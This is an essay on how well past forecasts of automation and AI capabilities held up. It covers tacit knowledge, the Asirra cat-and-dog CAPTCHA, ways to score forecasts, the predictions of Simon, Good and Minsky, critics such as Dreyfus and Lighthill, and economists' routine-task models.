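# Past forecasts of automation and the reliability of forecasts of AI capabilities

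## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be wrong

A forecast of automation is a claim that machines will be able to do some piece of human work by some date. People have made such forecasts about computers since the late 1950s, when programs that proved theorems and played board games were new. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), wrote in 1960 that the technical means to replace people in every function of an organisation would exist within "much less than twenty-five years", as Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

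Simon was forecasting a capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Scoring such a forecast requires a milestone, a capability defined precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has arrived. Simon did not always supply one. He also expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, and 42 years later Langlois wrote that this may or may not have happened, depending on what one counts as duplicating.

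Many forecasts were wrong about work that people do every day without being able to explain how they do it. Vague wording is also a problem, but it is not the main reason so many forecasts failed.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, started his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example, from his paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot tell how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words.

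Polanyi also cited an experiment in which people learned something they could not report. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years before accepting it in 1960.

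Programs written by hand depend on codification, which means writing down a task as explicit rules that a programmer can turn into code. Tacit knowledge was an obstacle because nobody could state it as rules. The economist David Autor later named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

The obstacle is a little narrower than it sounds, because a skill can be tacit for the person who has it and still be codified by someone who studies it from outside. One of Polanyi's own examples is a cyclist who starts to tip over and must steer into a curve on the side of the fall. The radius of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the angle of the tilt. Polanyi said that nobody learns to ride by following this formula, and he was surely right. But a machine with a tilt sensor and a motor on the handlebars could compute it many times a second. The hard cases are skills for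 which the outsider has no formula either, and for a long time recognising things by sight was one of them.

### Cats and dogs, by rules and by examples

Telling cats from dogs in photographs was once thought hard enough for computers that websites could use it to keep out automated programs. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) described a test that showed visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. People passed it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. Its designers expected computers to fail, "barring a major advance in machine vision".

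A programmer could try to tell cats from dogs by writing rules. The program receives each photograph as a grid of dots, with three numbers per dot for red, green and blue. *On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehri, 2015) gives the average size of 25,000 of these photographs as 360 by 404 dots, or about 436,000 numbers per picture. The programmer might start with "pointed ears mean cat", but Alsatians also have pointed ears, so a rule about muzzles has to follow, and then pugs need an exception to that rule. The bigger problem is that none of the numbers identifies an ear. The programmer first needs a rule that finds an ear in the dots, at any size and angle and in any light, and people cannot say how they do this themselves.

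The alternative is to start from photographs that people have already labelled. The programmer writes a formula with many adjustable values, called weights, which turns the numbers that make up a photograph into a probability that it shows a cat. A training procedure compares this probability with the label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It goes through all the training photographs many times. The programmer then tests the trained formula on photographs not used in training. Mehri used 20,000 photographs for training and 2,500 for checking along the way, and held back 2,500 for the final test.

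Nobody states what a cat looks like at any stage of training. The finished weights are a long list of numbers, and nothing in it can be read as a rule about ears. Polanyi had described people learning in a similar way. Students learn to identify rocks, plants and diseases from specimens in practical classes, and he wrote that what the pupil finds there by his own effort is "something we could not tell him".

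Machine learning worked on the Asirra photographs sooner than experts had expected. Hugging Face's page for a public copy of the photographs, *The Asirra data set*, cites an old informal poll in which computer vision specialists doubted that a program could classify much more than 60% of single photographs correctly without a major advance. Random guessing would get 50%. In March 2008, five months after the test's publication, Golle (2008) reported 82.7% in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*. A program with that accuracy gets all twelve photographs right about one time in ten. Golle chose to have the program measure colour and texture, and it learned from examples how to weigh them. Later entrants in a public competition used programs that also learned what to measure, and reached 98.9%, according to Mehri. If the errors are independent, a program with that accuracy passes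 the twelve-photograph test almost nine times in ten.

The 98.9% result required a lot of data labelled by people. The test's photographs came from a collection of three million that workers at thousands of American animal shelters had sorted by hand. The result also relied on a network called OverFeat, whose makers had already trained it on another collection, ImageNet, as *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) explains. People working through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had labelled ImageNet's pictures. The version described in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) had roughly 1.3 million pictures for training alone.

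In Mehri's own experiments, a simple network that learned only from the 20,000 labelled photographs got 47.8% of the test photographs wrong, barely better than chance. The error fell to 22.6% when Mehri first fitted part of the network to a million small, unlabelled patches cut from photographs. These results come from one deliberately shallow design, so they don't establish a general rule about how much data the task needs. They do show that many labelled examples and a training procedure are not always enough.

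Learning from examples removes the need to state the rule, but it requires data and feedback, meaning some way to tell the training procedure whether an answer was right. Here the label provides that feedback. Feedback is often easy to get for a mathematical proof or a piece of software, because a computer can run the test itself. When the result of a decision shows only after months, somebody has to wait and keep records.

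### Dates, order and use

While Polanyi's observation is about what people can state, Moravec's paradox is about which abilities are easy to build into machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines reach adult level on reasoning tests more easily than they reach a small child's level in perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) mentioned two computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, when the robotics of the time could only pick up the pieces unreliably. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives an example that spans decades. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but programs didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

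Moravec's paradox is about the order in which capabilities arrive and contains no dates. Forecasts usually contain both an order and dates, and either can be wrong without the other. The date error is the forecast year minus the year the capability arrived, so it is positive if the capability came sooner than forecast and negative if it came later. An order error is a mistake about which of two capabilities comes first. Simon's 1960 essay contains an order as well as dates. He thought problem-solving was close and that "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" would take much longer.

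A capability can also arrive by the forecast date and go unused. The deployment lag is the time between a working capability and its wide use. Simon distinguished capability from use more carefully than many later forecasters. He wrote that predicting we will be able to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms would use the computers for arithmetic. Simon expected the share of stenographers among employees to rise in that case, even though machines could take dictation faster than any of them.

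An invented example makes the scoring concrete. In 1970 Ana and Ben each forecast when machines will manage four tasks.

| Task | Arrived | Ana's forecast | Ana's date error | Ben's forecast | Ben's date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 1995 | 1975 | −20 | 2013 | +18 |
| Reading handwriting | 2005 | 1980 | −25 | 2011 | +6 |
| Taking dictation | 2015 | 1985 | −30 | 2009 | −6 |
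| Folding laundry | 2025 | 1990 | −35 | 2007 | −18 |
| **Mean date error** | | | **−27.5** | | **0** |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | | **6 of 6** | | **0 of 6** |

Four tasks make six pairs (*n* tasks make *n*(*n* − 1)/2). Ana's dates are wrong by almost 30 years on average, but she puts all six pairs in the right order. A school-leaver in 1970 could have relied on her list to choose the trade that would last longest, but an investor who relied on her dates could have gone bankrupt.

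Ben's mean date error is zero because his early and late errors cancel. Ignoring the signs, he is off by 12 years on average, and he has every pair in the wrong order. The mean date error therefore shows whether a forecaster tends to be early or late, but judging accuracy also requires the average size of the errors. The order score needs caution too, because guessing puts half the pairs in the right order on average, and with only four tasks a guesser has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole order right.

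Suppose offices did not widely adopt dictation machines until 2023, a deployment lag of eight years. Someone who scores Ana's dictation forecast by counting typists will record an error of −38 years instead of the correct −30. By the same method, a third forecaster who had said 2023 would look exactly right, although the capability arrived eight years before that date.

### Tasks that have not arrived yet

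The table has an arrival year in every row. Real lists of forecasts do not, and the gaps are not random.

If the same two people were scored in 2014, when machines could check invoices and read handwriting but could not yet take dictation or fold laundry, the obvious approach would be to leave out the last two tasks. Ben's mean date error would then become +12, making him seem far too cautious, and Ana's would become −22.5, making her seem less rash than she was. Both scores move in the same direction because the omitted tasks are the ones machines learned to do last.

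A better method counts each overdue task using the smallest delay it can still end up with. By 2014, dictation is already five years late by Ben's forecast, and laundry is seven years late. His mean date error can therefore be no higher than (18 + 6 − 5 − 7)/4 = +3 years. This is a correct upper limit rather than an exact value, and it falls with each further year that either task remains undone.

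Forecasts that are not yet due cause a subtler problem. Suppose someone in 2020 forecast that ten tasks would be automated in 2040, and two of them had been by the end of 2026. Those two each have a date error of at least +14 years. The other eight have no date error yet because they have not arrived, and they may arrive in 2035 or in 2070. Until 2040, an average over only the tasks that have arrived will always make the forecaster look too cautious. Anyone who claims that recent forecasters were too cautious has to account for this.

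There are two reasonable ways to score a set of forecasts when some are not yet due. The first is to take every forecast with a due date of 2026 or earlier and score it, whether AI could do the task early, on time or not at all. The second works where forecasters gave probabilities for each year. It uses those probabilities to calculate how many tasks they expected AI to be able to do by 2026, and compares that total with the actual number. This method also includes long-range forecasts. If AI can do two of ten tasks after six years, that may be well above what the forecaster expected or in line with it, depending on the probabilities.

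Missing tasks are much less of a problem for judging order. The order of a pair is known once one task has arrived, even if the other has not. In 2014 the order is known for five of the six pairs in the table, and Ana got all five right while Ben got all five wrong. Only the order of dictation and laundry is still open.

These measures let us test whether past errors have a consistent direction and whether they concern the same kinds of task. To test direction, we compute the mean date error separately for different periods and groups of forecasters and compare the signs. If the mean is negative every time, a reader can correct today's forecasts by moving them later. If the sign changes from one period to the next, no fixed correction will help, however large the errors were. To test for kinds of task, we sort the tasks before looking at the results, for instance by whether people can state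 the rules they follow, and check whether the errors are concentrated in one group. We sort first because, in hindsight, almost any task that machines have mastered can be made to look like one that always had rules.

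## 1957–1973: the founders of AI expect thinking machines within a generation

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to settle questions such as how much stock a factory should hold. Simon said it had done more for the factory manager than for the vice-president, because most executive decisions are "ill-structured", meaning that the goal is vague or nobody has a method for calculating the answer. He thought computers would soon make progress possible on these decisions too.

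Simon had prepared the address with Allen Newell, a colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer becomes world chess champion, unless the rules keep it out.
2. A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem.
3. A computer composes music to which critics grant considerable aesthetic value.
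4. Most psychological theories take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon admitted that the evidence consisted of very few programs. In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played a fair game of draughts, and a program that learned to tell the letters O and A apart by sight. His own example was the Logic Theorist, which he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs of theorems. It worked by trial and error guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that cut down the search. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* describes one of these heuristics, which was to compare the current state with the goal and choose a step that reduces the difference. Newell and Simon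 named the program as a co-author of a paper, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected.

### What became of the four predictions

Only the chess forecast has a milestone that everybody can agree on. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast instead of ten, so the date error is −30 years.

When the theorem forecast came true depends on how important the theorem has to be and on whether the computer must also come up with the statement it proves. A strict judge would say it came true only with the AI systems of the 2020s, more than fifty years later than Simon predicted. The music forecast is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify which critics have to approve. On a generous reading, it had almost come true before Simon made it, since the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957 and he had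 heard from "a competent judge" that the result was aesthetically interesting.

The fourth prediction, about psychologists, had not come true by its deadline. Simon and his colleagues had research money for computer simulation from about 1961, but most of the younger psychologists in their own department did not want to take part. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where the idea was welcome, had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those went on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the computer as a model of the mind only once they had personal computers of their own, from the late 1970s. So the forecast was right about the direction but at least a decade early.

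Langlois cites a 1994 interview in which Simon counted every prediction except the one about chess as fulfilled. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. He is hard to refute on music or psychology because of how he worded those forecasts. But the chess prediction, the only one an outsider could check, was off by thirty years, which is a reason to be wary of reading the others generously.

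*Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), by the mathematician Richard Bellman, opens with mock advice to would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." Bellman thought it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell answered in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) that they meant exactly what people mean when they use these words about human behaviour, but they gave no test for whether a machine's behaviour qualified.

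### Good, Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Simon put no date on the most sweeping claim in the 1957 address, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems that the human mind does. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. His guess assumed that one would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In his view, people could then use the machine to design a better one, setting off an "explosion" after which nobody would need to work.

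Good returned to the question several times. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and quotes Good's later answers. From 1965 Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.

| Year | What Good expected | Date | Range | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
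| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 1972–1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 | none given | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | none given | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984–2004 | 24 |

In the eleven years from 1959 to 1970, Good moved his predicted date to fifteen years later, although the target had also become more demanding. All the ranges in the table ended without such a machine. As of the end of 2026, the 1970 forecast is at least 32 years too early.

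In 1962, Good thought that most of the difficulty of building a thinking machine lay in matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard cannot play draughts. Going from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from the baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Good therefore expected the abilities that people share with animals to take most of the work, long before Moravec made a similar point about robots. He was wrong to think that a machine would have to acquire those abilities first, since Deep Blue won at chess without anything resembling the intelligence of a lizard.

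Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was 33 when he predicted in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before that had happened. He made a firmer forecast in 1967, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" and few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some point between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue's victory came at the end of that period, but chess is only a small part of the intellect.

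A much more extreme forecast is attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

There are good reasons not to score this quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it as soon as it appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computers at the time and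 demonstrated nothing. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes Shakey as ready to explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's recollection of his 1970 views is also weak evidence, because he may have remembered them as more cautious than they were. He recalled siding with John McCarthy, who liked to say that an intelligent machine would take somewhere between four and four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy saying anything like this dates from 1977, after optimism about AI had faded. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Minsky's 1967 text is the one to score because he wrote it himself.

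### How many people shared these expectations

Simon, Good and Minsky get quoted because they gave dates, which most of their colleagues did not. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers do not discuss how fast the field would move. Sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. A later collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI contains only five by early AI scientists from before 1971, which is very little evidence of what the whole field believed.

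Some people close to the field were more careful. In a 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's view that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected a period in which people and computers would work together, and wrote that it might last 10 years or 500.

Institutions of the time encouraged long-range forecasts. RAND, an American research institute with large government funding, invented the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published perhaps its most famous early use in 1964. Philip Tetlock's book on how poorly experts forecast was not published until 2005, so readers in the 1960s had less reason than we do to discount a confident specialist.

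The best evidence of what the field as a whole expected is a 1972 survey, which Donald Michie published in 1973. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were asked when computing systems would reach the intelligence of an adult human.

| Answer | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
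| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The first group was wrong. The second was almost certainly wrong too, since few people would say that a machine had reached an adult's level of general ability by 2022. The largest group was also the most cautious, and only its forecast could still be right. But a majority of those asked expected human-level machines within fifty years.

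The survey came after several years of disappointing results, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1962. Nobody seems to have asked them then, and Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey on the question until 2005. The respondents also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how confident they were.

### Simon on the corporation

In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". This is one of the lines that critics most often hold against him. His next sentence is about the jobs in which people would keep their greatest advantage, but out of context the line sounds like a forecast that people would soon have nothing left to do.

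Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, which economists had long used to explain trade. By this principle, work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In his example, an hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping but only 100 hours of stenography. A firm that uses its only computer for stenography therefore gives up 900 hours of saved labour for every hour the machine runs, so it will keep its stenographers and replace its bookkeepers. Simon applied the same argument to management. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at settling employees' grievances, the firm would use computers for the investment decisions and leave the grievances to executives.

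This argument is sound, but it depends on computer time being scarce. Suppose an hour of computer time costs as much as 200 hours of clerical work, and saves 1,000 clerical hours when used for arithmetic but only 100 when used for dictation. Employers would then use the computer for arithmetic and keep their stenographers. If the price falls to that of 50 clerical hours, using the computer for dictation also saves money, and stenographers can keep the work only if their wages fall by half. We can therefore use comparative advantage to predict which work people are likely to leave first, but not what the remaining work will pay.

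The RAND paper *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had made the related point that once programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility than on costs and other consequences.

Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that involves handling rough surroundings flexibly. His examples included some manual jobs, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving for which no program exists, and face-to-face services. He also expected more people to maintain the system that does the work and fewer to do the day-to-day work themselves. Langlois thinks the essay holds up remarkably well as a description of a service economy. That seems fair for the kinds of jobs Simon described, but the essay was much less accurate about what machines would be able to do by 1985.

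He did not think that machines needed human senses to take over a task. He argued that one can cope with an unpredictable environment either by building something flexible enough to deal with it or by simplifying the environment. Langlois illustrates the choice with the American West, which the first explorers crossed on foot. Railway companies later laid tracks, and a locomotive that could not have climbed over a boulder then carried far more than any walker. Similarly, a factory can deliver every part to the same spot at the same angle, so the machine doesn't need to look for it. A forecaster who assumes that a machine must do a job the way a person does may therefore predict its automation too late.

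### Did the founders overlook perception?

According to a familiar story, the founders of AI took chess for the highest form of intelligence and forgot about seeing and walking, which people do without effort. The part about chess has some support. In 1983, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed great chess would reveal the core of human intellect. The two pointed out that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

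The part about perception does not fit Simon, who in 1960 considered automating the eyes, hands and legs "much further" off than automating problem-solving. His view was close to what Moravec described decades later as Moravec's paradox. Good's lizard is another exception.

Simon underestimated how long machines would take to match people at both problem-solving and the work of eyes, hands and legs. He expected problem-solving by about 1970, and machines for "any and all human functions in organizations" well before 1985. He thought replacing eyes, hands and legs was "much further" off than problem-solving, but his dates left at most fifteen years between the two. Minsky made a similar mistake about sight. At a 1961 panel discussion, he said he would bet that a 1950s computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone does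 arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

Simon was only partly right even about the order in which machines would match human abilities. His order holds if problem-solving means chess, since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and programs did not match people at finding cats in photographs until the 2010s. But he wrote about duplicating the problem-solving and information-handling of the brain, and by that standard machines arguably matched the eyes first. His ranking holds up best for the hands and legs.

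His larger error was about judgment. In the 1957 address he promised that heuristic programs would soon help executives with vague and novel decisions. About nine years later, Klahr and Leavitt examined how companies were using computers in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. Computers had taken over payrolls and other routine clerical work and were helping with stock control and production schedules. Heuristic programs existed in universities but were hardly visible in industry, and the jobs of top managers had changed little. Klahr and Leavitt still expected heuristic programs to spread within a few years after a coming wave of information systems.

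Simon (1973) still argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that AI would need unknown kinds of problem-solving processes to handle ill-structured ones. If he was right, the vice-president's work differed from the production clerk's only in degree, and more programming of the same kind would automate it too. A forecaster who believed this had no reason to allow extra time for automating work that requires judgment.

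### Objections to the methods and objections to the machine

Some people doubted these forecasts because they thought the programs of the day could not do what their creators hoped. These skeptics turned out to be largely right, unlike those who thought no computer ever could.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, belonged to the first group. He had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began. At the 1961 panel he accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if the brain is a machine. But he said that one machine can imitate another only if somebody describes the other exactly and completely, and nobody could do that for the brain. This is the obstacle of tacit knowledge in an engineer's terms. He listed pattern recognition, judgment and insight among the things that were unusually difficult for computers.

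Shannon also suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would take a different type of computer, in which each function is spread over a group of components and no single component does anything easy to describe. This is a good description of a trained neural network, where no individual weight stands for a particular rule. He was less right about the hardware, because these networks run as programs on digital computers, though vastly faster ones than he had. He was also right in 1963, when he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

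In the same article he warned that predictions are usually far too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. His caution about AI came from the particular difficulty he had identified, not from pessimism about technology in general.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was a little more sceptical than Shannon, though he told the audience that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static and based on outdated practices. Minsky offered bets about the IBM 704 but gave no date, so he could never lose them. Pierce called the bets nice but asked how long everyone would have to wait.

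Machine translation drew both kinds of objection. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translating requires intuition, since the elements of two languages do not match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. He supported this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser answers that the theorem did not stop human brains from being intelligent, so it is hard to see why it should stop machines. Shannon agreed with Taube that machine translation was poor. He thought the programs worked only on grammar and would need at least a primitive notion of meaning, which might take some time and significant innovation.

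In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The American government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The committee was right about the immediate prospect, but computers now translate scientific texts well, using systems that learned from enormous numbers of examples. Taube's claim that the task was beyond computers was therefore wrong. If these systems have no intuition, then translation does not require it.

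In 1965, RAND published "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence," a report by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher trained in phenomenology, which studies experience as people live it. His central claim was that people do not think by applying explicit rules to separate pieces of information, as the programs of the time did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of making a midnight snack, which Langlois also uses. A person at the refrigerator ignores almost everything that could logically matter because they have many expectations that nobody has ever written down. A program working from rules needs those expectations too, but its programmer cannot list them.

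Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", which sounds like an objection to any digital computer, however it is programmed. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but was impressed by it. He thinks Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and made clear elsewhere in the text that he meant computers programmed with the techniques of the day. Langlois, citing a 1979 edition of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do*, says Dreyfus held that computers will never be able to do what human brains can. Dreyfus's writing supports both readings. His narrow claim about rule-based programs has held up well, but computers can now do most of the things he gave as examples for the broad one. AI researchers rarely replied to the report at the time, and their replies often misstated its claims.

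The mathematician James Lighthill wrote the last of the major criticisms, a 1973 report for the British government. One of his main points was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step a program looks ahead. With 30 choices at each step, there are 900 sequences of two steps but about 590 trillion sequences of ten. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need almost nineteen years. A program can therefore do well on a small demonstration and be useless on a problem a few steps longer. Heuristics reduce the number of choices, but a programmer has to know which choices are safe to ignore. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of the report.

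Lighthill's point was about search. Faster computers later made the search in chess manageable, and the programs that succeeded at recognising photographs did not search through chains of rules. Daniel Hillis remembered that AI was growing explosively at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he arrived as a student in 1974. A few years later it was clear to him that the early successes had been only simple demonstrations, and that the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

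Correct criticism of a method could still hold back research. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks can compute. Russell and Norvig report that funding for research on neural networks of any kind soon dwindled to almost nothing, yet neural networks were later trained to recognise cats and translate languages. A funder who concluded from proofs about simple networks that the whole approach was hopeless made the same kind of unjustified inference as Taube.

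Muehlhauser asked himself what he would have believed at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of reading, and mostly optimists such as Simon and Minsky to talk to, he thinks he might well have shared their expectations. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He concedes that he cannot read the old texts without hindsight. But Shannon had explained his doubts in terms of a specific obstacle, which a careful outsider could have checked against the programs of the day.

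By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had become wary of giving dates for human-level machines. The collection of 65 forecasts contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three use the growth of computing power to estimate when computers will match the processing power of the brain.

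## 1973–2015: economists expect unwritten skills to stay human

During the 1970s, many AI researchers who no longer promised general intelligence turned to programs meant to do one specialist's job using rules taken from specialists. These programs became known as expert systems, and companies began buying them in the early 1980s.

An expert system combines a long list of if–then rules with a separate program that works out which rules apply to a given case. R1, the first commercial success, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. A simplified rule might be to add a controller if an order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it. By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. Two years later the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which together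 saved it about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each and far less than R1 saved.

R1's task suited the method because engineers had designed the parts and knew which ones fitted together. Specialists who had learned mostly from practice were much harder to interview. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the main promoters of expert systems, called extracting specialists' knowledge the field's bottleneck. In their 1983 book, he and McCorduck admitted that specialists often don't know exactly what they know. A doctor would agree to a rule, then remember patients it didn't fit, and the exceptions could number in the thousands.

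Each new exception also has to fit with the rules already in the program. A program with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules. In most pairs, the two rules never affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs where they do.

Enthusiasts expected medical specialists to pool their knowledge in a system that would diagnose better than any doctor. A 1984 *Fortune* article called such developments "years and years away" and predicted that expert systems would outperform human experts in only a few, very specialised jobs. Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued that the programs mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. That year the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned a panel of colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". The boom collapsed a few years later, so the cautious forecasters were right about expert systems.

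Computers had done well where somebody could write down the rules and badly elsewhere. After two failures in a row, many people concluded that this would always be true.

### Routine and nonroutine tasks

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane gave this lesson its most influential form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They wanted to explain why firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates, and they looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (2013), an update of that paper, Autor and Price explained that a task is a unit of work that produces something, while a skill belongs to the worker.

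In this scheme, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people don't understand the rules well enough to program them. Autor and colleagues quoted Polanyi on this last point. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to punched cards. Modern computers were far faster, but somebody still had to specify what the machine would do in every situation.

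The economists also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gave them four groups.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks |
| **Expected effect of computers** | They replace people | They make cognitive workers more productive and barely affect manual ones |

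A small mathematical model connects these groups to wages. In its simplest case, where routine and nonroutine tasks matter equally, output is

*Q* = √((*R* + *C*) × *N*)

*R* is routine work done by people, *C* is routine work done by computers and *N* is nonroutine work. Adding *R* and *C* means a firm can swap one for the other. Multiplying by *N* means the firm needs both routine and nonroutine work, since output is zero if nobody does the nonroutine part.

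Suppose the price of computing halves. People doing routine work compete with computers, so their pay per unit of work also halves. Firms buy computers until they have four times as much routine work for each unit of nonroutine work. Pay for nonroutine work then doubles, because each unit of it has more routine work to build on. For example, a lawyer who can search old cases quickly is worth more to a client. Some routine workers respond by moving to nonroutine tasks.

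To test the model, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 jobs on 44 scales. The researchers chose five scales to represent the kinds of task in the model. For example, finger dexterity represented routine manual work, and planning and directing activities represented nonroutine work with people. They combined the ratings with data on the jobs Americans held between 1960 and 1998. On each scale, the average worker of 1960 is at the 50th percentile.

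| Kind of task | Change in average percentile, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|
| Nonroutine, dealing with people | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine, analytic | +6.8 |
| Routine manual | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | −4.9 |
| Routine cognitive | −8.7 |

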